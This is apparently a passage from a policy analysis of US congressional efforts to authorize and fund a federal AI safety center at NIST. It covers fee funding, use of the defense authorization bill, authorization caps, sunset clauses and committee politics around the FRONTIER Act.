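The Great American draft would go further and let the center collect fees from large AI developers and licensed auditors, then spend them without an appropriation. If ten companies each paid $3 million a year (an invented figure), the center would have $30 million even if appropriators gave it nothing. But the fees could only cover costs, and collecting them would be optional. They would also protect the center's budget better than its purpose, because they could pay for any of its 27 duties.

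### Passage inside the defense bill

None of the center's bills is likely to get much floor time before this Congress ends in early January. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for Obernolte's bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the committee vote in June.

The usual solution is to attach a small bill to the defense authorization, which Congress passes almost every year. Few members would vote against a defense bill that includes a military pay raise to stop a center at NIST. Obernolte's bill would amend a 2020 AI research law that Congress enacted as part of the fiscal 2021 defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 bill by mid-October.

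The defense bill is best suited to a security purpose. A senator on the Armed Services Committee can more easily justify including tests for AI-assisted weapons than tests of whether a model obeys its developer. Negotiators also settle much of the final text in private, where they can drop a clause that a committee approved in public. A defense authorization also wouldn't give the center any money.

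### When an authorization is too small

Obernolte's bill could make it harder to increase the center's budget. It would authorize $20 million a year, but the White House has asked for $27 million for 2027. Since an authorized amount normally caps appropriations, supporters of the larger sum would have to ask Congress to waive its rules.

Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" at the committee meeting and proposed $100 million a year, according to Roll Call. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed and that the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for a floor vote. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts whom the center could hire outside the normal hiring and pay rules.

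Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. But he didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he feared that a large sum would attract opponents. Everyone on the committee could vote for $20 million, and they postponed the argument about whether it was enough.

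The bill would also expire five years after enactment. Congress often keeps funding programs whose authorization has lapsed, as it did with pandemic preparedness, so the center could survive. But its legal duties would end, and a later administration could again change its work by announcement. Howard Lutnick did this when he focused the center more on the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). A statute would have let him change the center's emphasis but not abandon a duty Congress had made mandatory.

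### Opponents can read the text too

A narrow purpose under a bland title works best if opponents don't notice it or don't mind it. At the June committee meeting, opponents were clearly reading the details of the blandly titled Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the bill to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She didn't offer the amendment because, she said, the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did.

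Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a statement from her office that Republicans had blocked proposals on data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. The same Republicans accepted the work on AI agents, interpretability and autonomous AI research. They seem to have objected much more to social and economic causes than to technical work on advanced AI. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow catastrophe program, but the technical amendments were mild. Assessing "trends" in autonomous research is much easier to accept than testing whether AI could escape human control, and the vote came before Trump called AI takeover a hoax.

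When Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American draft, one safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's definition of catastrophic risk didn't satisfy everyone who feared a catastrophe, partly because the draft would also have overridden state laws that some of them wanted to keep.

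In July, legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language to the bill on containing AI models, in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He evidently thought the incident had made the narrow purpose easier to state openly.
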